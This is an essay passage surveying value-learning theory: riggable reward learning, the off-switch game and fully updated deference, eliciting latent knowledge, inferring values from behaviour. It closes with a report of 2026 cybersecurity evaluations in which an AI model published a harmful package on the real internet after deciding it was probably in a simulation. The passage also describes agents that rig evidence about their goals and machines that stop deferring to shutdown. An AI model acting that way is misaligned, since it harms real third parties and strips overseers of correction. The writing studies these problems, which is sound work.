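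*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying every computable plan. Suppose the agent has carried out some plan, such as jumping off a ledge, exactly five times and never does so again. There is a computable environment that matches the actual one until the sixth attempt and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must try a sixth time, and by the same argument a seventh. The proof assumes that near-maximal reward forever isn't available in the actual environment, since an agent that had it could stop exploring.

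Suppose that some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent whenever a certain recognizable opportunity arises. If the opportunity keeps coming back, the agent takes it again and again. Its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and its chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. Otherwise, such opportunities eventually stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated in that case, because a real-world agent that can no longer do anything that might destroy it has lost most of its abilities. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who isn't allowed a pen. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent therefore ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, and a slightly weaker result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

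One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't test it, but it bothered him that he would never know what he might be missing.

Bostrom's rule doesn't require asymptotic optimality. An agent that maximizes expected utility explores only while exploring seems worth the risk, as Cohen and colleagues show with an example. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 up to some unknown step and 1 from then on, but it has an even chance of giving 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to at least 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. If the action would have given 1 from step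 200 on, the agent never finds out. Accepting that loss is sensible when the alternative is to keep trying dangerous actions.

### Leaving the exploring to a mentor

The agent could instead let someone else choose the risky actions. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor would, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero.

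*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) adds protection against the agent's own mistakes. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, which is the lowest expected reward the policy gets in any of these models. It also samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior. If the mentor's expected reward under the sampled models exceeds the agent's worst-case value by a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also does this if its worst-case value is zero.

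This agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. For any event that a program of limited complexity can recognize, the agent considers a model that matches the actual world until the event happens, after which reward is zero forever. Until then, the model makes the same predictions as a true model of the world, so no observation can lower its odds relative to the true one. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always consults this model, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will do something else or ask the mentor.

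The designers have to choose β, but they don't have to describe the event or even think of it. The probability that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β)/(*cw*), where *w* is the prior probability of the actual world and *c* is the pessimistic model's prior divided by *w*. For *w* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.001, getting this bound down to 1% requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter note that *w* would be much larger in practice if the mentor acted for a long time before the agent took over.

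The agent can still outperform its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, the agent will choose the better action more than half the time. But the theorem applies to good novelties as well as bad ones. An agent cautious enough never to be the first to poison a lake may also never plant a forest unless the mentor does it first. No computer could run the agent as defined, except with very simple sets of models.

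### An agent too afraid to look

Caution can also come from the prior, in which case it may have nothing to do with real danger. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a *dogmatic prior* that can make AIXI, the ideal reward maximizer, follow almost any computable policy π forever.

They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ over all computable environments and build a further environment, ν. It behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The dogmatic mixture is

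$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small positive number. The weights may add up to less than 1, and after normalization ν has a share of 1/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.01 this is 99%.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give its observations the same probability, so its belief in hell stays at 99% whatever it sees. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the expected value of disobeying is at most 0.01/1.01, slightly less than 0.01. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. But if it disobeyed once and wasn't punished, that would permanently refute ν.

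Suppose our agent is 99% sure that opening any sealed envelope will destroy everything of value. Planting without reading is worth 7, and reading first is worth 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, so the agent will never read the letter. Watching other people open their mail won't reassure it if its hypothesis is that only its own disobedience causes the disaster.

Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each symbol it predicts correctly. If the policy π gets only every third symbol right, the agent will stick to π and earn 1/3 on average, although guessing 0 or 1 at random would earn 1/2. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to sets of environments that do not contain the agent's own mixture.

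The dogmatic prior is consistent with the earlier convergence theorems because it still gives every computable environment some probability. For ε = 0.01, a program translated from the original language needs only about 7 extra bits, which adds at most about 7 bits to the total prediction error. The agent even learns the true value of the policy it follows, but not the value of actions it never takes. A bad prior that would cause a forecaster to make a few mistakes can therefore make an agent miss everything it could reach only through an action it is afraid to take.

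Some agents don't have this problem. An agent that cares only about its next reward can't be deterred by threats about the future, and a sufficiently patient agent that knows it can recover from any mistake will learn to act well. Designers could also add an urge to explore, but Leike and Hutter point out that the agent would then have to do things it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The agent can't tell on its own whether its fear is justified or comes only from its prior. People might be able to tell it, if its prior lets it treat what they say as evidence.

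### Changing the evidence about one's values

An agent that is neither reckless nor afraid may still overwrite the letter, which is worse than remaining ignorant. Bostrom warned that an agent can do this if its goal is whatever is written in the letter when someone reads it. If forging the letter carries no penalty and the easier goal counts as worth 10, forging scores 10 and reading scores 9.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define what has gone wrong. Their agent learns which reward function is right while it is already acting on what it has learned. A learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions given a complete history of actions and observations. It is *riggable* if the reward function the agent expects to end up with, averaged over what may happen, depends on its policy. In Bostrom's notation, a process can't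 be rigged if

$$\sum_{w}P(w\mid E,y)\,P(V(U)\mid w)$$

is the same for every action *y* and every utility function U. This sum is the probability that U will turn out to be the right function.

Their main example is a child choosing between two careers. The child asks one parent, and that parent's answer becomes the child's goal. The child can get a reward of 10 under the banker reward function but only 1 under the doctor reward function, because banking is assumed to be the easier goal. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it learns nothing by asking and picks its goal by picking a parent. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. It accepts a loss under both reward functions in order to be judged as a banker.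 Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice for some relabeling of the reward functions.

They also trained agents on a small grid with two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step. Before asking either parent, the agent counts each career as half right. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the standard agent with one whose goal is whatever she would say if asked.

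| What the agent knows | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Correct value | Other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
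| Parents agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent knows what it would hear and avoids hearing it. In the third row, it can't make the answer more likely to be banking, so the process isn't riggable, but it can still choose which parent's coin toss decides. Armstrong and colleagues show why this matters with another example. A coin toss will decide which side an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent will be rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Each reward function still has a one-half chance, but the agent will make the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

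They therefore define a stricter condition. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment alone, and the agent derives its probabilities from that rule and its beliefs about which environment it is in. In the last row of the table, the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the environment, and asking either parent reveals it.

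If the author's original letter fixes the goal, forging a new one is useless. The probability that the original asked for trees is still 0.7, so the forger can expect 7 from planting them and has lost the chance to get 9 by reading the original. More generally, the agent's average posterior equals its prior, so it can choose how much to learn about its values but not which way the evidence will point on average. By Good's theorem, learning more then never lowers its expected value, provided that gathering the evidence has no downside of its own, so the agent has a reason to protect the evidence.

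Armstrong and colleagues give a method that turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. The agent works out what it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy, such as going straight to the mother. The right goal could even be what a person would have written in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. But the designers must define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can apply. They also lose the ability to correct the process while the agent is running, because a process that people can modify during that time will almost certainly be riggable.

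### When the agent stops asking

An agent that can't rig the evidence still has no reason to keep consulting people once it has learned what it needs. This weakens many researchers' hope that uncertainty about values would make machines accept correction.

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine both try to maximize what the person values, but only the person knows what that is. In their "off-switch game", the machine can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose planting is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting has an expected value of 4, and switching off has a value of 0. If the person always knows whether planting is good, waiting has an expected value of 7, because the person switches the machine off when planting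 would be bad. This is another instance of Good's theorem, with the person's decision as the free observation.

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 10*e*, so the machine should wait only if *e* is below 0.3. More generally, with these stakes, it should wait if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. As the machine learns, its chance of error falls. Once it is 99.9% sure that planting is right, it will not wait for a person who errs one time in twenty. If the person shouts "stop" anyway, the odds that planting is right fall from 999:1 to about 53:1, and the machine keeps planting.

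Yudkowsky calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. People might tell an AI to let them switch it off because they know something about its true goal that it doesn't. He argues that the AI would usually do better by observing them to learn what they know and then pursuing the goal on its own. Once it has taken in all the evidence it can get, it has already accounted for their wish to switch it off.

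This is harmless if the machine has learned the right values, since stopping it would then be a mistake by the person's own standards, but the off switch is there in case it has learned the wrong ones. If W leaves out the true values, or the machine's model of human error is wrong, the machine can become certain of something false and dismiss every protest as human error. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that mistakes in the machine's assumptions can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

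Smitha Milli and colleagues had defended a middle position in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They proved that a robot that infers an imperfect person's preferences can do better than one that follows every order, so being more useful requires some disobedience. They also studied how a robot could detect that its model of the person is wrong, and concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience. This helps with errors the robot can detect, but a model that fits all of a person's behavior may still be wrong about what the person values.

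More recent work shows that the machine can be right to stop asking long before it is certain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) describes a game in which the person and the machine each see things the other can't. Even if the person is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy sometimes has the machine act without asking. Suppose only the machine can see whether the ground is wet or dry, and only the person knows whether the saplings are alders or pines. All four combinations are equally likely, and the person and the machine can't talk to each other.

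| Ground | Alders | Pines |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 5 | −5 |
| Dry | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always waits, the person can't tell what the ground is like, and the best average they can achieve is 1. If it waits on wet ground and plants at once on dry ground, the person can infer from its waiting that the ground is wet, and the average rises to 2.25. But the machine then plants alders on dry ground even though the person would have stopped it. Garber and colleagues also found that letting the two exchange a limited message can make the machine defer less.

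Assistance games have become practical on a larger scale. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant called AssistanceZero to help people build houses in the computer game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals they had. People needed fewer actions with its help. This is evidence that machines can learn a person's goal while helping, though in a setting where wrong guesses are easy to correct.

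Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent several utility functions in strict order of priority, with deference to people and keeping the off switch working ranked above the task. Deference therefore doesn't depend on the agent being uncertain. However sure it becomes about the task, no gain there can outweigh a loss in deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent defers in a single round of the partially observable game. In the sapling example, it would wait every time and average 1 instead of 2.25. The designers also have to specify what counts as deferring, and they can't leave the agent to work that out through the same learning process that the off switch is meant to guard against.

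## Applying the value criterion within a world

Suppose the agent knows everything about the actual world that its choice cannot affect. Each action *y* then leads to a single possible world, *w_y*, and Bostrom's rule tells the agent to choose the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_U U(w_y)\,P(V(U)\mid w_y)$$

If the worlds include every fact that bears on value, P(V(U) | *w_y*) should be 1 for the right function and 0 for every other.

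The formula also needs V to pick out exactly one function. If the letter is blank, no function satisfies V, so every plan scores 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. If V is true of both the tree function and the school function, the formula adds their values with equal weight, even if the author would have weighed them differently.

### Moral facts that no observation reveals

A description of a world could include every physical and psychological fact without settling which utility function satisfies V. Suppose V is "the utility function that is morally right", and an agent that knows all these facts gives the tree function a probability of 0.6 and the school function 0.4. The agent can keep a single world *w*, in which P(V(U) | *w*) is 0.6 for the tree function and 0.4 for the school function. Or it can split *w* into two worlds that differ only in which function is morally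 right, and give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the right project is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, planting trees has an expected value of 6 either way. So the designers can always make P(V(U) | *w*) zero or one by splitting worlds, but this doesn't help the agent find out which function is right.

If moral facts don't affect what anyone observes, the two worlds are observationally equivalent, so no observation will change the odds that the agent's prior gave them.

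Many philosophers think that the basic moral truths are the same in every possible world. Worlds differ in how much suffering they contain, but if suffering is bad in one, it is bad in all of them. On this view, one of the agent's two worlds is impossible, and the 0.6 only reflects the agent's uncertainty about which one. Learning more about the actual world would show the agent where there is suffering, but not whether suffering is bad.

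The agent might treat people's moral opinions as evidence. Suppose thoughtful people approve of planting with probability 0.8 if trees are what matters, and 0.3 if schools are. Learning that they approve would then raise the probability of the tree function from 0.6 to 0.8. But the agent cannot check those two figures against cases where the moral truth is independently known. It can check whether people are well informed, consistent and inclined to agree after discussion, but it has to rely on its prior to judge how likely people with these qualities are to be right.

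If the designers choose a criterion such as "what people would want after thinking things through", the agent faces a psychological question that observations can help answer. But if what is right does not depend on what people want, the agent may become certain of the wrong utility function.

### Which letter, and in what sense

A criterion about the letter has to specify a time, so that the agent gains nothing by overwriting the text. Bostrom points out on page 196 that the designers then also have to define time. If they point to a clock and define time as the movement of its hands, the agent may conclude, correctly under that definition, that it can change the time by moving the hands. The agent could know what people mean by "time", but its criterion would still refer to the clock.

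Even with the right letter at the right time, V might refer to the words on the paper or to what the author meant. These differ if the author wanted trees but wrote "plant tees". On pages 197 and 198, Bostrom describes a proposal by Yudkowsky for such cases. The AI's goal is to bring about some property F. It knows little about F at first, and it treats what its programmers say about "friendliness" as information about F. It models how the programmers learn and communicate so it can correct their typing errors and their misunderstandings of friendliness. The programmers can also give it hypotheses that start with a high probability and that it may revise later, such as that misleading the programmers is unfriendly.

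The agent needs to know which influences on the programmers' words count as errors. A slip of the pen is an error, and a false belief about the soil probably is too, but a childhood in the woods that made the author care about trees probably isn't. All three helped cause the text of the letter, and an agent that knew the complete causal history would still need a rule for when to stop correcting.

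The agent must also match the criterion to something in its own model of the world. Hibbard notes that designers could write a utility function directly in terms of the model if they knew the environment completely, as in chess, and could not write one at all if they knew nothing about it. They know the physical world only partly, so they might specify a person, for example, by name, address and recordings.

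### When the agent's theory changes

The match between a value criterion and an agent's theory of the world may fail when the agent adopts a better theory. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. His example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects, it may no longer be clear which states satisfy the goal. An agent that cares only about its own observations avoids this problem because the list of possible observations stays the same. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about what happens in the world.

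His method translates the utility function from the old model to the new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. A matrix T*ˣ* gives the probabilities of moving between states after action *x*, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe in each state. A map φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a second map ψ goes the other way. If the maps are good, the agent can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating its state into the old model, taking the action there and translating back. De Blanc chooses the maps that minimize the total error of such predictions in both directions:

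$$\sum_x\Bigl[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)\Bigr]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

The subscript 0 stands for the old model and 1 for the new one. D is relative entropy, summed over the columns of the matrices. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. A program that started from random maps and improved them step by step produced the following translation in the best of ten runs. The last row applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the third location.

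| New location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old location it counts as | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was the third location | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The translation of the original goal is what most people would expect. For the other goal, the agent should now stand in the fourth location. The old third location was both third from the left and second from the right, and the method keeps "second from the right". If the designers meant "third from the left", the translation is wrong, and neither model contains the information needed to determine what they meant.

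The method also uses only the models' predictions. Suppose an agent's old theory distinguished trees with a spirit, worth 10, from trees without one, worth 0. The two kinds behave alike and never turn into each other, and the new theory has only trees. De Blanc's formula is then minimized by counting each tree as half one kind and half the other, so every tree is worth 5. A person who stopped believing in tree spirits would be more likely to conclude that no tree had that value, or that trees had been valuable for some other reason all along.

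De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. The method also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and possible actions.

### Concepts that survive a change of theory

The designers would need to worry less about translation if V used only concepts that any good theory would contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains its concept. A *latent variable* is something that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

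- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** Either of X₁ and X₂ alone is enough to determine Λ.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. One can measure it in any sufficiently large region, and regions that are far enough apart have nothing else in common. If the first agent's latent variable is natural, and the second agent's variable fully explains how X₁ and X₂ are related, then the first agent's variable is a function of the second agent's, because a variable that fully explains the relationship must determine anything that can be learned from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

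This guarantee also requires redundancy. The second agent can use X₁ itself as its explanation, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. The first agent's variable is a function of this explanation only if X₁ alone determines it. The second agent could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine the variable too.

The result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, a person tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and records which side came up more often in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about that record. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

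The author's charitable gifts illustrate the conditions. In the earlier example, the agent starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the letter is about trees or schools. One gift reduces this only to 0.72 bits on average, so the letter's topic is far from redundant between two single gifts. The topic is very nearly natural between two batches of a hundred gifts each, because either batch almost determines it.

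But this works only if the gifts depend on what the letter is about. If the author gives to whichever friend asks, the two batches show only a habit of giving. A natural latent need not exist, and the theorem doesn't say that the things people value are natural latents. Whether a person is in pain may be roughly a natural latent if their face, voice and behavior each reveal it, but this is much less clear for a fish. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that agents still have to find out which words refer to which latent variables.

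### Knowledge that the criterion does not reach

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Christiano, described the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the cameras will show under each plan, and people choose a plan by looking at the predicted video. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People would then see a diamond in the video, even though the AI's model may represent the theft.

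The designers could train a second network, called a reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?", but only on cases where they know the answer. A reporter that accurately translates the model's internal state will do well on these cases, but so will one that answers with whatever a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers only when people are fooled, and people cannot label those cases correctly. If V depends on the second reporter, the AI can satisfy V with a picture of the diamond, even though its own model contains the correct answer.

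In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues searched a language model's internal activity, without using human labels, for a feature that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, as their probabilities of being true must. Using this feature to answer yes-or-no questions was somewhat more accurate than using the model's own output. But Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many other features meet the same condition. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the method could find a feature that tracked the added word instead of the truth.

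Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result in the same year. They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. A simple classifier, trained on the models' internal activity in questions without Bob, recovered most of the right answers when Bob was present, even for harder questions. This shows that a model's internal activity can contain a right answer that the model does not report, and that people can sometimes extract it. The researchers could check their method because they knew the right answers, whereas designers would not know what a sealed letter says.

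### What complete knowledge of behavior leaves open

Most criteria that people would want refer to a person's values, which may not be written down anywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an agent could know exactly what that person would do in every situation and still be unable to infer their values from this alone, because people don't always act in accordance with their values.

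A person can be modeled as a reward function R, which rates every action in every situation from −1 to 1, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The agent knows the person's behavior π and looks for a planner p and reward function R such that p(R) = π.

Suppose the author gives to forestry when alone, but to a school whenever a friend asks in person. One natural explanation is that the author values forestry and finds it hard to refuse friends. Other pairs of values and dispositions lead to exactly the same behavior.

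| What the author values | How the author chooses | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Forestry | Chooses well, but gives in to friends | Plant trees |
| Nothing | Acts this way regardless of values | Anything |
| Doing exactly what they do | Always takes the best action | Keep the author's behavior as it is |
| Not doing what they do | Always takes the worst action | Stop the author from behaving this way |
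| Harm to forestry | Chooses badly, but gives in to friends | Cut down trees |

The second, third and fourth rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. In the second, the planner produces π whatever the reward function is, and the reward is always 0. In the third, the reward is 1 for each action the author actually takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The fourth row reverses both parts of the third, and the fifth does the same to the first.

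Further observation won't help, because the agent can already predict everything the author will do. If the author were known to be perfectly rational, watching them in enough different environments would determine their reward function, apart from its zero point and scale. That method fails here because each planner describes the author's mistakes differently.

One might expect the agent to dismiss the strange pairs because they are complicated, but they are among the simplest. Let K be the length of the shortest program that describes something. A program that describes any suitable pair (p, R) also describes the behavior, after a short addition that applies p to R. And a program that describes the behavior needs only a short addition to produce a degenerate pair, such as the planner p_π that always outputs π, with a reward of 0. Therefore

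$$K(p_\pi,0)\ \le\ K(\pi)+c_1\ \le\ K(p,R)+c_1+c_2$$

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the lengths of the additions. No pair can be much simpler than a degenerate one.

The natural explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify the author's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect appeared stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's values has to include the size of each such error. If this makes the natural pair 100 bits longer than a degenerate one, the universal prior gives odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 against it. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the natural pair is longer, and their argument assumes a reasonable programming language. In a language built for the purpose, the right pair could be encoded as a single 0,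 but the language's designer would already have to know which pair is right.

The reversed pair in the last row is a problem even without the conjecture. It differs from the natural pair by only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. If the agent gives both the same probability, the values of U and −U cancel for every plan, and the author's love of forests has no effect on what the agent does. If one pair is ten bits shorter in the agent's programming language, the agent will be about 1,000 times as confident in it as in the other, so the choice of language would determine whether the agent concludes that the author loves forests or hates them.

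### Assumptions that could settle a person's values

People judge each other's values all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few simple ones will be enough. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would exclude the last two rows of the table. Assuming that people sometimes act against their own values would exclude the third row.

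An agent could also observe how people attribute values to one another and learn to do the same. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because those attributions are behavior that the agent can predict. But the designers would have to decide that V refers to these attributions, and choose whose attributions to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently, and in which people assessed their own values differently when the questions came in a different order.

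Looking inside the author's brain would provide more data. *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about learning a utility function good enough for an AI to maximize, allows for unlimited data of this sort, including how people react in simulated surroundings with false memories. One commenter replied that the AI would still "need to know how to interpret that data". This seems right, although the brain may make some interpretations much less natural than others. If a signal in the brain strengthens whatever behavior came just before it, most people would take the signal as a sign that something went well. The designers still have to make that assumption, though it is fairly modest.

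Another commenter suggested asking people how they want their lives to go while they work out their values, then learning their full utility function only from the lives they would prefer. The post's author replied that this assumes people are right about how they want their lives to go. For instance, people may say they want to be free from manipulation when they would be better off hearing the AI's arguments about what they care about. Several people in the discussion also worried that a person's values may depend on which moral arguments they hear first. If so, current facts about the person may not determine a single utility function.

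De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic. He recommends giving the AI prior information about what people believe and value. If a man takes a can of anchovies off a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An AI that already knows he hates anchovies will favor the second explanation.

De Font-Reaulx also argues that an AI can infer values that a person has never shown in their behavior. He has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone who knows he values his health can tell he wouldn't want one. He calculates the value of an outcome by adding its intrinsic value to the difference it makes to other things the person values. Suppose a vaccination lowers a woman's chance of flu from 0.3 to 0.1, and having flu is worth −10 to her. The vaccination is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her, even if she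 doesn't value it for its own sake.

This is a good answer to the worry that human values are too complicated to predict in new situations. It also suggests that an AI could easily tell that people don't want an unprecedented catastrophe. But it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes that people usually act to get what they want. Reversing the sign of every intrinsic value in the calculation reverses every other value too. On that reading, the woman wants flu and gets vaccinated because she always chooses badly, and her values fit together just as well. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what the AI should do when a person values something because of a false belief, as when a smoker values smoking because he thinks it's harmless.

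### A criterion that nobody can compute

The criterion could instead be the result of a calculation. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposes one involving a modeled human brain with an idealized computer. To his knowledge, this was the first precise proposal of its kind that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. As Bostrom explains on page 200, the designers first collect a large amount of data on how a particular person's brain responds to inputs. They then define that brain's model as the simplest mathematical one that fits the data. They don't have to find the model, because the criterion only needs a definition.

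If the laws of the universe have a short description, the best specification of a person's behavior may consist mainly of a description of the whole universe rather than of the person, as Christiano (2011) pointed out in *Hazards for formal specifications*. The result may also depend on whose brain the designers model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long, as discussed in the blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*. In the post's example, hunger makes people less charitable but may also help them to sympathize with others, so the designers would have to make a moral choice about whether the modeled person can be hungry. According to the post, many such choices might lead to the same result, but this is too uncertain to rely on.

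Once the designers have made these choices, the result is the same in every possible world, so evidence about which world is actual cannot settle it directly. Suppose an agent that can't finish the calculation gives the tree function a probability of 0.6 in every world. Whatever evidence E it gathers about the world, it gets

$$\sum_w P(w\mid E)\,P(V(U)\mid w)=0.6\sum_w P(w\mid E)=0.6$$

The evidence changes the weights of the worlds, but the probability stays at 0.6.

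Observation can still help indirectly. A pocket calculator's display is evidence about a sum if the agent has reason to trust the calculator. No machine will display the result of Christiano's calculation, but the agent could observe what people conclude after a month of reflection, or run small parts of the calculation itself. How much the agent can learn about the final result from this evidence depends on how the evidence is related to the result, which is again a mathematical question.

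Standard probability theory offers little help with such questions because it requires an agent to give every mathematical truth a probability of 1, as if the agent already knew the answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) develops a theory for agents that don't know every mathematical truth. Its algorithm treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as market prices and adjusts them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The probability of any provable statement approaches 1, but the algorithm is far too slow to use, and a real agent may have to act long before its probabilities are accurate.

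The agent may not need to compute the value criterion's exact result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's utility function to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly. Mathematicians can estimate that number with a tiny relative error, but the estimate doesn't show whether the number is odd or even. Similarly, an agent could be confident that the modeled person would not want everyone to suffer, and rule out many terrible plans, even if it couldn't tell whether the person would choose trees or schools.

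## How AI agents judged whether their surroundings were real

In 2026, several AI agents wrongly answered a fairly simple question about whether their surroundings were real. They were breaking into computer systems as part of a test, and some of those systems belonged to real companies. The agents were Anthropic language models, not value learners of the kind Bostrom describes. But whether their actions were acceptable depended on a fact they had to find out for themselves, as it does for the agent with the envelope.

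The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the real internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents, and Anthropic added a fourth in a longer assessment in September. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

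It isn't obvious what it means for a language model to believe something, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about it. They read each model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out between actions, and interrupted copies of the runs to ask the model questions. They also edited the record of a run, let the model continue, and checked whether it acted differently. They used tools that describe a model's internal activity in words as well, although those descriptions are sometimes made up.

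### Three views of the same internet

Mythos 5 reached the internet about 30 actions into a run of 1,881. It soon decided to publish a harmful software package in a public registry, expecting its fictional target to install the package from there. At action 81, it wrote that the registry's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

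According to the July account, Mythos 5 had two reasons for believing the systems were staged. It didn't recognize the *certificate authorities*, the organizations that vouch for the identity of websites, and it took the systems' date, 2026, as proof. Both the authorities and the date were genuine. When 15 outside systems installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

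The later dates and unfamiliar names were weak evidence that the surroundings weren't real. A language model's training data end some time before anyone uses it, so it should expect to see some of both on the real internet too.

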